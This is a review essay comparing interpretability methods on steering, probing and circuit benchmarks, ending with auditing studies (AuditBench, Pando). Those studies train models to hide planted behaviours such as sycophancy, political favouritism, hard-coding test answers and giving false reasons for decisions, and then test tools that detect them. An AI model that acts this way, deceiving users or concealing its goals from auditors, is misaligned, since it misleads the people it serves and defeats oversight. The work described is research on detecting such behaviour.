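Arad and colleagues describe this as a nearly threefold improvement, but much of it was already present in their own rerun without filtering. Filtering multiplied the rerun's score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the higher unfiltered score. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, while AxBench had used an OpenAI model.

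The way Arad and colleagues averaged ratings may be another cause. Wu and colleagues describe the harmonic mean as a score for each answer, while Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over five answers and then took the harmonic mean of the averages. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Each answer's harmonic mean is 0, so the average score is 0. But the average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score and can raise it a lot, so the SAE scores from the rerun are not directly comparable with AxBench's figures for ReFT-r1 and LoRA.

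The filtered average also covers only the concepts whose feature passed, while the AxBench averages for other methods cover all 500. Layer 20 is near the middle of the 42-layer model, where output features are scarce, so the 0.546 may be an average over few concepts. Scoring ReFT-r1 on the same concepts would have made the comparison fairer.

The comparison between filtered and unfiltered features is still good evidence, because both used the same judge and the same averaging. It shows that a test that takes little compute can predict which SAE features will steer the model. BlackboxNLP cites the result as a sign that negative findings need not be final, though the result comes from the workshop's own organisers.

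### Choosing and naming features with labels

Jørgensen and Hansen used labeled posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to match SAE features with the posts' tags. A feature matches a tag such as "baseball" if it is active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely active in other posts. They applied the method to 11 forums, from cooking to physics, at layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B. They developed it on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so layer 17 and the other four forums were held out. On several forums, steering with the selected features scored about as well as AxBench reported for LoRA.

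Jørgensen and Hansen offer several reasons why AxBench underestimated SAEs, some stronger than others. Their complaint about steering strengths is weak, because Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept. They also note that AxBench used less sparse SAEs, but when Jørgensen and Hansen tried both kinds, sparsity made little difference.

The choice of feature and its description matter more. When they used 100 random features with their original Neuronpedia descriptions, the results were similar to AxBench's. Features that their method selected steered better than random ones even with the original descriptions, so the selection itself helps. Surprisingly, dropping the output score from the selection worsened steering only slightly.

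Their concepts were also easier. Prompting improved too when the concepts were Stack Exchange tags instead of Neuronpedia descriptions, possibly because the model understands a plain tag better. LoRA might also have improved with the tags, so the near-tie probably overstates how well the SAEs did against it. The comparison with prompting is sounder because both methods used the same tags. The SAE features nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating alone, though that rating ignores any damage to the rest of the answer.

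Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge gave a zero for the concept to some answers that were plainly about the tag or something close to it. In a small trial, Danish undergraduates tended to rate some aspects more generously than the judge, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured any method.

### Do labels do the work?

Labels alone cannot explain the differences in steering, because Arad and colleagues improved it without labelled examples, and SAE-A had labels but didn't improve. A good way of choosing features helps, and labels are one source of information for that choice. Labels clearly explain most of the difference in detection, where they closed nearly all of the gap between SAEs and probes in AxBench.

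Both replies show that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for the concept a user has in mind. Arad and colleagues dropped the concepts whose features failed the filter, and Jørgensen and Hansen searched all pairs of features and tags for the 50 best matches. Someone who wants a model to write about chess needs a good feature for chess, even if the SAE has a better one for baseball. ReFT-r1, by contrast, learns a new vector for whatever concept the user describes.

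The difference can be large. Suppose an SAE has a good feature for 40% of concepts, which scores 0.55, and scores 0.10 on the rest. Its average over the good features is 0.55, but its average over all concepts is

0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.28

These numbers are invented, but a rerun of AxBench could easily supply real ones. The rerun would keep the list of concepts fixed, let every method use the same labels to choose or learn its direction, and count a missing feature as a failure.

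### Is prompting a fair rival?

Gemma's training in following instructions helps prompting, but AxBench also put prompting at a slight disadvantage. For each concept, it used the best of 14 strengths for the internal methods but only one prompt, written by another language model.

The test nevertheless suits prompting for a reason that has little to do with tuning. AxBench describes every concept in words, and the most direct way to use a description is to put it in a prompt. Steering would be more useful where prompting doesn't work. When Anthropic's researchers wanted to know how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves if it doesn't recognise a test, they could subtract a vector for awareness of being tested. A prompt assuring the model that it was not in a test might well have made it more suspicious. AxBench contains no cases like this, so its ranking is fair only for concepts that a user can ask for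 in words.

Jørgensen and Hansen defend SAEs on other grounds. They describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to a model and concede that this makes it less useful in products. But they think it is valuable to researchers because a successful edit confirms what a feature stands for. A prompt can't provide that evidence because it doesn't single out a feature.

### SAE features against ordinary probes

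Comparing methods on detection alone is simpler than also comparing them on steering, because an ordinary classifier can be trained on an SAE's features with the same labels used to train the rival method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of this kind. It uses 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows from another. The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and the core results also held on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

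They hoped that SAEs would help when training data are poor. An ordinary probe has to learn a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and with few examples it may learn the wrong one. If an SAE already has a feature for the concept, a classifier only has to identify that feature. For each dataset, they therefore took the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on those.

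Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with five standard classifiers on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. Each classifier could try ten settings. To make the comparison fair, they first picked whichever classifier did best on validation data and measured how well it did on new test data. They then added SAE probes to the options and repeated the procedure. This avoids the common mistake of picking the best SAE probe by its test results, since with enough probes, one will probably win by luck.

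With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The harder conditions gave no better result:

| Condition | What changed | Result of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | No average gain |
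| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of training labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted test data | Eight datasets with translated or otherwise altered test texts | Worse than logistic regression |

For the last two conditions, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because the validation data would have misled the practitioner.

One of the shifted datasets shows how an SAE feature can fail. The task was to recognise whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. The feature represented an English phrase rather than the idea of a living room. When Kantamneni and colleagues checked the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one.

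Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure in March 2025, on a task closer to AI safety. The team trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on kinds of prompts absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes generalized well to the new prompts. Probes on small sets of SAE features could learn the original task but generalized less well. The two studies are fairly strong evidence against using SAE probes as monitors, since a monitor will receive prompts unlike its training examples.

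Kantamneni and colleagues also explain why an earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for SAE probes. Anthropic had used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. Switching to Anthropic's approach raised the share of datasets where SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the non-SAE baseline use the whole text too, with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the share fell to 8.7%. Anthropic's baseline had taken the highest value of each raw activation entry, which works poorly because single entries rarely mean anything. More than half of the apparent gain had come from this weak baseline, as with the triplet losses in metric learning.

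Across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, probing performance rose slightly in newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The SAEs were more useful for finding problems in the datasets. In CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one SAE feature was active on ungrammatical text, including many sentences labelled as grammatical. A majority vote among three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample. On those disputed sentences, the feature agreed with the vote more often than a logistic regression did, presumably because the SAE was not trained on the wrong labels.

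In another dataset, a feature for full stops separated AI-written from human text well because the AI texts usually ended with one. Kantamneni and colleagues later used logistic regression to find both problems too, so SAEs weren't strictly necessary. But they had found them with SAEs first, and existing websites make it easy to look up what a feature responds to.

*Position* reconciles the conflicting results by arguing that SAEs are weaker for acting on concepts researchers already have and stronger for discovering new ones. AxBench and the 113 datasets fit the first claim, because the researchers supplied the concepts in both. The second claim has less support from head-to-head tests. The dataset problems are suggestive, but nobody timed the methods or counted how many problems each one found.

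### Results from 2026

The 2025 finding that prompting beats every internal method on AxBench no longer holds, at least at layer 20 of the two Gemma models. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains its edits to imitate a steering prompt's effect on a model's activations. On the layer-20 concepts, one version scored higher than prompting, several forms of LoRA and the strongest earlier steering methods in both models.

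The gain came from answers that included the concept more fully. On the smaller model, the answers also became noticeably less relevant to the instruction, but the harmonic mean can still rise when one rating falls, as long as that rating doesn't reach zero. The method's success also depended partly on prompting, because it learned to copy behaviour that prompts had produced. In other tests in the same paper, models followed instructions better with prompting and steering together than with prompting alone, although some became less coherent. The two methods may therefore be more useful in combination than as alternatives.

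SAE-like features have also done better in newer steering methods. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) adjusts sparse features step by step in whichever direction moves the text towards the goal, rather than amplifying one feature by a fixed amount. The goals were the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme teachers use to classify tasks from remembering facts to creating something new. The method came first on five of the six under AxBench's score.

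Sparsity explains only part of the sparse method's improvement over a standard contrastive steering vector. On the "understand" level, the sparse method scored 0.950, the same kind of optimisation on ordinary activations scored 0.907, and the contrastive vector scored 0.752, so most of the improvement came from the optimisation. On the "evaluate" level, the sparse method scored only slightly higher than optimisation on ordinary activations (1.399 versus 1.389). Every method did poorly on "remember", where the model has to give a bare fact without its usual elaboration.

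Other researchers have questioned how well AxBench's ranking generalizes. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that concepts taken from SAE features are often very specific and aren't organized from broad to narrow, and that AxBench samples its instructions instead of designing them to test a particular concept. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) points out that AxBench covers only English, and tests steering across languages. Given what happened to the "living room" feature in French, a method's rank in English may not reliably predict its rank in other languages. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) evaluates steering on several dimensions, which could reveal losses that a single average hides, such as the drop in relevance on the smaller Gemma model.

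## Comparisons on locating mechanisms

A steering test such as AxBench checks whether an edit makes a model write about a topic. Mechanistic researchers usually ask narrower questions, such as which part of a model tracks whether a subject is singular, and whether the model uses that part to choose the verb form. Two benchmarks, CausalGym and MIB, score methods on such questions. CausalGym is older and smaller, but it tested probes and differences in means alongside DAS.

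### CausalGym

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven ways of finding a direction in a model's activations, using 29 grammar tasks and Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One task uses pairs of sentence openings. For example, "is" should follow "The author near the senators", and "are" should follow "The authors near the senators".

Each method learned a direction from 400 such pairs. On 100 new pairs, the researchers ran the first opening, swapped in the second opening's value along that direction, and measured how far the model's preference moved from "is" to "are". The swap was the same for all seven methods, so only the direction differed. The score was

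log( [p(is) / p(are) before the swap] × [p(are) / p(is) after the swap] )

If the model favours "is" by 20 to 1 before the swap and "are" by 20 to 1 afterwards, the score is log(20 × 20), or about 6. If the swap changes nothing, the score is 0. The table shows averages over all tasks for the largest model.

| Method | Causal effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
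| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| k-means clustering (no labels) | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| First principal component (no labels) | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had the largest causal effect at every model size, but it was the only method that trained on the model's output. The others used only activations and, in some cases, labels. To test how much this mattered, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task. They kept the sentences in the same two groups but replaced "is" and "are" with the unrelated words "dog" and "give". A probe learns the same direction as before, because the groups haven't changed, and that direction does little to make the model output "dog". DAS learns a new direction for the new words, which often does make the model output them.

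Selectivity is the effect on the real words minus the effect on the control words. By this measure, DAS led only in the three smallest models, and its lead in one of them was only 0.01. The probe overtook DAS at 160 million parameters, and the difference in means overtook it at 1.4 billion.

These results date from early 2024 and cover only English grammar, one family of models and single directions.

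### How MIB works

In 2025, Mueller and colleagues extended this kind of test to whole circuits with MIB, a benchmark with two tracks. In the circuit track, a method has to find the subgraph of the model that carries out a task. In the causal variable track, it has to find where an activation holds a particular variable, such as whether a sum requires carrying a one.

The tasks are short and have definite answers. Besides the sentences about Mary and John, they include addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions whose answer appears in the prompt, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The causal variable track adds RAVEL's questions about a city's country, continent or language. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. MIB pairs a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right.

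MIB pairs each item with a fixed second prompt, called the counterfactual input, that has a different right answer. To test a circuit, the benchmark patches everything outside the circuit with activations from the counterfactual input. These activations push the model towards the other answer, so a good circuit has to keep the model on the original one. Researchers must upload their circuits to the leaderboard to get a score on the private test set.

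### Two scores for a circuit

MIB measures a circuit's faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

where m is the model's preference for the right answer over the counterfactual one, measured as the difference between their raw output scores. The empty circuit is the model with everything patched. Suppose the intact model prefers the right answer by 3 and the fully patched model prefers the wrong one by 3, so that m is −3. A circuit that also reaches 3 has f = (3 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 1. A circuit that reaches 6 has f = (6 + 3) / 6 = 1.5. That can happen because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer.

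The benchmark computes f for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges, and derives two scores from the resulting curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

A method whose circuits have f = 1 at every size gets a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. One whose circuits have f = 1.5 at every size gets a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5, so it does better on CPR but worse on CMD.

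Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, suggest using CPR to find the components that help a model do a task, and CMD to explain everything the model does on that task. CMD is the better choice for an explanation because a circuit that outperforms the model is an inaccurate account of it.

The choice of metric can change which method ranks higher. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, a method that scores whole components instead of edges had the highest CPR of any method (1.87), but its CMD was 0.33, much worse than the 0.09 of ordinary edge attribution patching.

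One variant of edge attribution patching scored well on both metrics for the same task in Gemma, with a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. These scores must come from different sets of circuits, because if the average height of the curve (CPR) is 3.2, the area between the curve and 1 (CMD) is at least 2.2. The benchmark probably selects edges differently for each score. A reader who sees both scores on the leaderboard could easily assume that they describe the same circuits.

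### What MIB found about circuits

Edge attribution patching and its variants were the strongest methods on CMD. On Llama, the ordinary version averaged 0.08 over five tasks, compared with 0.41 and 0.45 for two methods that score whole components and 0.74 for random circuits. Part of this gap arises because MIB counts all of a component's outgoing edges towards circuit size, so methods that select whole components reach the size limit quickly.

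The strongest variants of edge attribution patching use integrated gradients. The ordinary version measures the model's sensitivity at a single point, while these variants average it over several points between the two inputs, which takes more computation. They often did better than the ordinary version on the smaller models, but not on average on Llama.

MIB also includes InterpBench, a set of small models built to contain known circuits. Results on InterpBench only partly agree with those on ordinary models. One variant of edge attribution patching estimates the effect of setting an edge to its average value, and another estimates the effect of setting it to its counterfactual value. The averaging variant did better on InterpBench, scoring 0.78 against 0.73, but its CMD was worse on all 11 combinations of ordinary model and task. The CMD test patches with counterfactual values, so it may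 favour a method that scores edges in the same way.

Even a perfect score would only show where a computation happens. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that MIB and similar benchmarks test whether a method finds the right components, but hardly any benchmarks evaluate explanations of what those components do. The paper uses InterpBench to build a benchmark for such explanations.

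### DAS, neurons and SAE features

In the causal variable track, MIB scores methods by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that change the answer as predicted. DAS can swap along any direction it learns. For the other main methods, MIB divides the activation into fixed units and trains a mask to select which units to swap. The units are raw neurons (single entries of the activation), SAE features or principal components. The simplest baseline swaps the whole activation. The table gives percentages for Llama, averaged over layers.

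| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Carrying a one | Answer's position | Answer's letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 | 77 | 94 |
| Raw neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 | 47 | 66 | 86 |
| SAE features | 64 | 50 | 55 | 38 | 58 | 80 |
| Principal components | 62 | 48 | 53 | 37 | 53 | 65 |
| Whole activation | 53 | 47 | 47 | 35 | 46 | 77 |

DAS had the highest average of the original methods on 13 of the 14 combinations of model and variable that Arad and colleagues list. SAE features had a lower average than raw neurons in all 12 comparisons that included both, on Gemma and Llama. At each method's best layer, SAE features beat neurons in three of the 12, by one point each time. The complaint about labels in AxBench doesn't apply here, because the mask that selected SAE features was trained on the same kind of pairs as DAS.

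Some of these variables are easy to find at the right layer. At Llama's best layer, swapping the whole activation changed the answer's letter as predicted 100% of the time, so no method could do better. The averages across layers are more informative because they include layers where a method has to separate the variable from other information.

Newer work on circuits also supports using neurons as the unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons with SAEs put neurons at a disadvantage. Those comparisons used the output of a feed-forward block, where the last matrix has already mixed the neurons together. On a test of subject–verb agreement in Llama, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the block's outputs.

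SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons until the researchers also changed the method for scoring components to RelP. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and the gap with SAE features closed. The results also broadly held on two Gemma models. But the test sentences followed four simple templates, with only 40 held-out pairs for each, so the results may not apply to more varied text.

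### Does the test favour methods trained to intervene?

DAS trains on almost exactly what these benchmarks measure. This gave it an advantage over every rival in CausalGym, and the control task suggests that this advantage explains much of its lead. DAS also found causal effects in an untrained Pythia model, which had not learned any grammar.

The control may penalize DAS too heavily, however. Finding a direction that makes the model say "dog" doesn't show that the different direction DAS found for "is" and "are" is spurious. In two case studies on the 1-billion-parameter model, DAS and the probe largely agreed on which words and layers mattered, although DAS found larger effects.

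In MIB the advantage is smaller, because the masks for neurons and SAE features also train on swaps. DAS probably beats the masks because it can choose any direction, while a mask can only select from a fixed set of units. That flexibility helps if the model stores a variable across many neurons, but it also risks finding illusory subspaces.

MIB's main score is a fair test for someone who only wants to change a variable reliably, but it lacks the control needed to learn what the model normally uses. A benchmark could add this control by running every method a second time with arbitrary answers, as CausalGym did, and reporting both results.

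Such a test could include probes. The causal variable track accepts any reversible transformation of the activation, so a researcher could rotate the activation until its first coordinate lies along the probe's weight vector, and then swap that coordinate. CausalGym did essentially this in 2024.

### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for a contest in 2025. Three teams entered a total of eight methods for locating circuits, and a fourth team entered two for locating variables.

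Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing circuit methods. Their best entry averaged the edge scores from three versions of attribution patching and a slower method, edge pruning, which trains a mask over the edges. They tuned the pruning on validation data to minimise CMD − CPR, aiming to improve both scores at once.

Nikankin and colleagues kept the usual edge scores, but they resampled the data and dropped edges whose effect kept changing sign, seeming to help on some samples and hurt on others. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from the model's input to its output. Their method did well on the sentences about Mary and John in GPT-2 but poorly on the same task in Qwen, where its CMD was 0.57, compared with 0.72 for random circuits.

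The first two teams produced the leading circuit entries. The table compares them on the three combinations that both of them ran.

| Model and task | CPR, combined methods | CPR, edge selection | CMD, combined methods | CMD, edge selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 2.43 | 1.89 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Qwen, names | 1.88 | 1.71 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 1.19 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

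Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly won, because the best method seems to depend on the metric. The first two rows show the same split as the example with f = 1 and f = 1.5. But the edge-selection entry leads on CMD by only 0.01 in those rows, and the combined entry wins on both scores in the third. The third row's result is also uncertain, because the private multiple-choice test has only 50 questions.

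Nikankin and colleagues' method did not consistently improve on existing ones. They ran it on nine combinations of model and task. By the organisers' figures, its CMD, for which lower is better, beat the best existing method's on two, tied on two and was worse on five. On multiple-choice questions in Llama it scored 0.45, against 0.09 for ordinary edge attribution patching.

The organisers' tables also seem to mix results from two test sets. The entries were scored on the private set, but the figures for one of the strongest existing methods match those that Mondorf and colleagues report for the public set. Mondorf and colleagues also report that method's private results. Compared with those, their combined entry raised the average CPR from 1.59 to 1.83 but left the average CMD at 0.03, so it found circuits that perform the task better but don't match the model more closely.

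The variable-locating team, Hirlimann and colleagues, added non-linear functions to DAS. On Llama, the simpler of their two versions raised the average for continent from 75 to 84, for country from 58 to 70, and for language from 63 to 72. It did not improve the average for carrying a one. These are the largest gains in the contest, but the worry about flexible methods applies to them even more than to DAS. Arad and colleagues cite work showing that a sufficiently expressive non-linear method can locate almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't contain, and they call for more controls.

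### Why so few teams entered

Four entries is a small number, given that BlackboxNLP (2025) received 99 submissions in total. The entries also came from fewer than four independent groups, because eight people worked on both the combined-methods entry and the variable-locating one. The edge-selection team included Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, who helped create MIB and organised the workshop.

Most of the 99 submissions were about other subjects, from backdoors in multilingual models to Chinese grammar, so there were fewer potential entrants than that number suggests. But at least some work at the workshop would have suited the contest, such as a faster version of path patching for finding circuits, which was not among the methods that Arad and colleagues describe.

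The timetable may have discouraged people from entering. According to BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task*, the contest opened on 14 May and results were due on 1 August, which left about 11 weeks to learn a new benchmark. The leaderboard was also still unfinished, and the code history of mib-bench, its Hugging Face account, includes a fix made that summer for ARC submissions. BlackboxNLP announced a 15 August deadline for ordinary workshop papers, so a researcher with a new method could skip the contest and submit one of those instead.

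Limited computing power was probably another obstacle. Mondorf and colleagues ran only the three compulsory combinations, none of which used a model larger than the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen. Arad and colleagues mention limited memory, long running times and access to graphics cards as possible reasons for the many gaps in the results.

The required format also excluded some researchers. A circuit method had to produce either a score for every edge or a set of nine circuits, and a variable-locating method had to supply a trained transformation, its inverse and the code to run them. Researchers who explain a circuit by hand have none of these to submit. The variable track required more and drew one team, while the circuit track drew three. That is consistent with the format keeping researchers out, but it is very weak evidence.

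Entrants got some academic credit, since they could publish a report of up to four pages in the proceedings. But BlackboxNLP judged entries on novelty as well as effectiveness, so a researcher who carefully tuned an existing method from another paradigm would have had less to gain, even though head-to-head tests need that kind of work.

Nobody appears to have asked the people who stayed away why they did, so it's hard to say which reason mattered most. A small first contest is not necessarily a failure, since the speech recognition contest grew in its second year. Interpretability researchers have not had a comparable second round, and BlackboxNLP's 2026 call includes the reproducibility track but no shared task.

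The organisers kept the MIB leaderboard open after the contest, but researchers can use the benchmark without comparing their methods with the best entries on the leaderboard. When Arora and colleagues tested RelP on MIB in 2026, they copied the scores of older methods from the original MIB paper and left out the contest entries. They describe RelP as the best-performing method of its kind on the benchmark, but its average CMD on Llama was 0.08, the same as for ordinary edge attribution patching. They also reported only the best of several RelP variants, which gives the new method a small advantage.

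## Comparisons on finding hidden behaviour

In MIB, researchers name a variable in advance and each method has to find where the model stores it. Checking a model before release is harder, because nobody can say beforehand what there is to find. To learn which methods help, researchers use model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular hidden behaviour. They then see whether an investigator who doesn't know what the behaviour is can find it.

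Researchers can compare rival paradigms by planting a hidden behaviour in a model, because they know the right answer. The methods don't have to produce the same kind of output, since an investigator can turn a list of SAE features, a steered reply or an ordinary chat transcript into a guess in plain English. A method's value is then how much it changes the share of correct guesses.

Early tests of this kind used human investigators. In one game from 2025, three of four teams found the hidden objective. But people who have learned the answer can't play again, so comparing a dozen tools would take a huge number of teams. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from the same year, showed that AI agents could investigate instead.

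### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI investigator to compare tools on 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The researchers planted each behaviour with either sample conversations or invented documents describing it, then used milder or stronger training to stop the model from admitting it.

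The investigator, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and set its instructions. In 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one other tool. At the end of each investigation it named ten possible behaviours, and another language model judged whether any matched the planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for every pairing of target and configuration.

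Several of the tools are black-box, meaning they need no access to the model's internals. With text completion, the investigator drops the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. With prefilling, the investigator supplies the opening words of the model's reply. Each tool also came in a scaffolded version, in which a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts and returns all the results together.

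| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| None (the default agent) | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering (internal) | 22.3% |

The five internal tools were two kinds of steering, SAE features, the logit lens and activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's activations. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, the document-trained models with milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on the conversation-trained models with the same milder training. On models with the stronger training, the investigator's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower with these tools than with plain chat.

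How well text completion worked also depended on the type of target. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of investigations of document-trained models with milder training and 82.6% with stronger training. Since its overall figure was 58.0%, it must have averaged only about 31% on the conversation-trained models. For the hardest group, conversation-trained models with stronger training, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points. The headline ranking therefore mostly reflects results on the document-trained models, which were trained on thousands of documents about their own behaviour.

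The best tool can vary a lot from one behaviour to another. One group of models, for example, argues against regulation of AI when specific laws come up. The default agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 investigations of an easy version of the model. The count rose to 8 with SAEs, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded text completion. No internal tool helped to find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. User sampling found it in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations of the models with milder training, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic and the investigator then tried making the same claim.

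The comparison between black-box and internal tools is not quite even, because scaffolding has such a large effect. The same three black-box tools were no better than plain chat until a second model did the sampling in bulk. The internal tools also had aids, such as filters that removed incoherent SAE features, but most returned a fixed analysis of 50 generic prompts that the investigator couldn't redirect. Part of the gap between the 58% result and the internal tools' results may therefore come from how much material the investigator could request.

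### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. In one test, a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether a tool's output contained strong evidence of it. Tools that did well in such tests often failed to help the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the investigator didn't use the tool it was given. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the investigations where it had that tool. Other tools gave misleading results. Models under honesty steering often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort pursuing them. Even on the easiest targets, it did 11 points worse with honesty steering than without.

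The investigator also misread good evidence. One model wrote fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. Its active SAE features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a strong hint, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. It made similar mistakes with black-box evidence, so misreading evidence is not a problem specific to interpretability.

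A judge who knows the answer will spot hints that an investigator could miss, so the tests without an investigator probably overstate a tool's practical value. The tests with an investigator may understate it, because a more capable model than Claude Haiku 4.5 might have made better use of the SAE features. Sheshadri and colleagues say the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. A future comparison could run each tool with both a weak and a strong investigator and report whether the ranking changes.

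Tuning can also change the ranking. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) retested honesty steering with new training pairs for the vector and a different way of applying it. On AuditBench's document-trained models, the investigator found 83–91% of the behaviours with the new version, compared with 35–39% with the original steering tool and 42–44% with no steering. This roughly matches scaffolded text completion on the same kinds of model, though the figures come from separate sets of runs. A tool that had hurt performance in the original test became one of the best, at least on the easier half of the targets.

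### Pando and the elicitation confounder

A tool that examines a model's internals adds nothing if the investigator could have found the behaviour by asking the model. In a test without a good black-box baseline, the tool would still appear to work. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder and built 720 small models to control for it.

Each model is a version of Gemma-2-2B that reads ten facts about a case and answers yes or no. Scenarios include whether to buy a car and whether to break a safety policy. The answer follows a planted rule that uses one to four of the facts, for example "yes if oversight is low and logging is off". A third of the models learned to state their true reason when asked. Another third had no training in giving reasons, and the rest learned to give a confident false reason based on facts the rule doesn't use.

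The investigator receives ten cases with the model's answers, plus one tool's output on those cases. GPT-5.1 uses this material to write a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies the rule to about 90 new cases. The score is the share of the model's answers that the rule predicts correctly.

Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much internal access can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in nats (about 1.44 bits each), that the tool's output adds about the model's answer to a new case, beyond what the investigator already has from the ten examples, the case itself and any explanation. If I is 0.02, the gain is at most √0.01 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule fully and truthfully, I is zero and so is the possible gain.

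A tool can raise accuracy only by changing the investigator's estimate of how likely "yes" is, and the gain can't be larger than the average change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, caps that average change at √(I / 2), which gives the bound. The bound is informative only when I is small. A yes-or-no answer contains at most 0.69 nats, and at that value the bound allows a gain of 59 percentage points, more than the 50 points between guessing and perfect accuracy.

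The bound also assumes that the investigator makes the best use of the evidence. A real investigator may reason badly about the ten examples, and a tool could then help by pointing out something the investigator could have inferred from them. A measured gain therefore does not prove that the tool found new information inside the model.

The table gives the percentage of answers predicted correctly, with margins of error of about two points either way. RelP and the gradient method both score how much each fact contributed to the model's answer.

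| What the investigator gets besides ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP scores | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient scores | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
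| Nothing, with a program that assumes a decision tree | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the model for a reason works best when its answers are truthful, but is slightly worse than using no tool when they aren't. RelP beats using no tool by 3.7 to 6.4 points in all three conditions. SAE features, the logit lens and circuit tracing give no reliable benefit.

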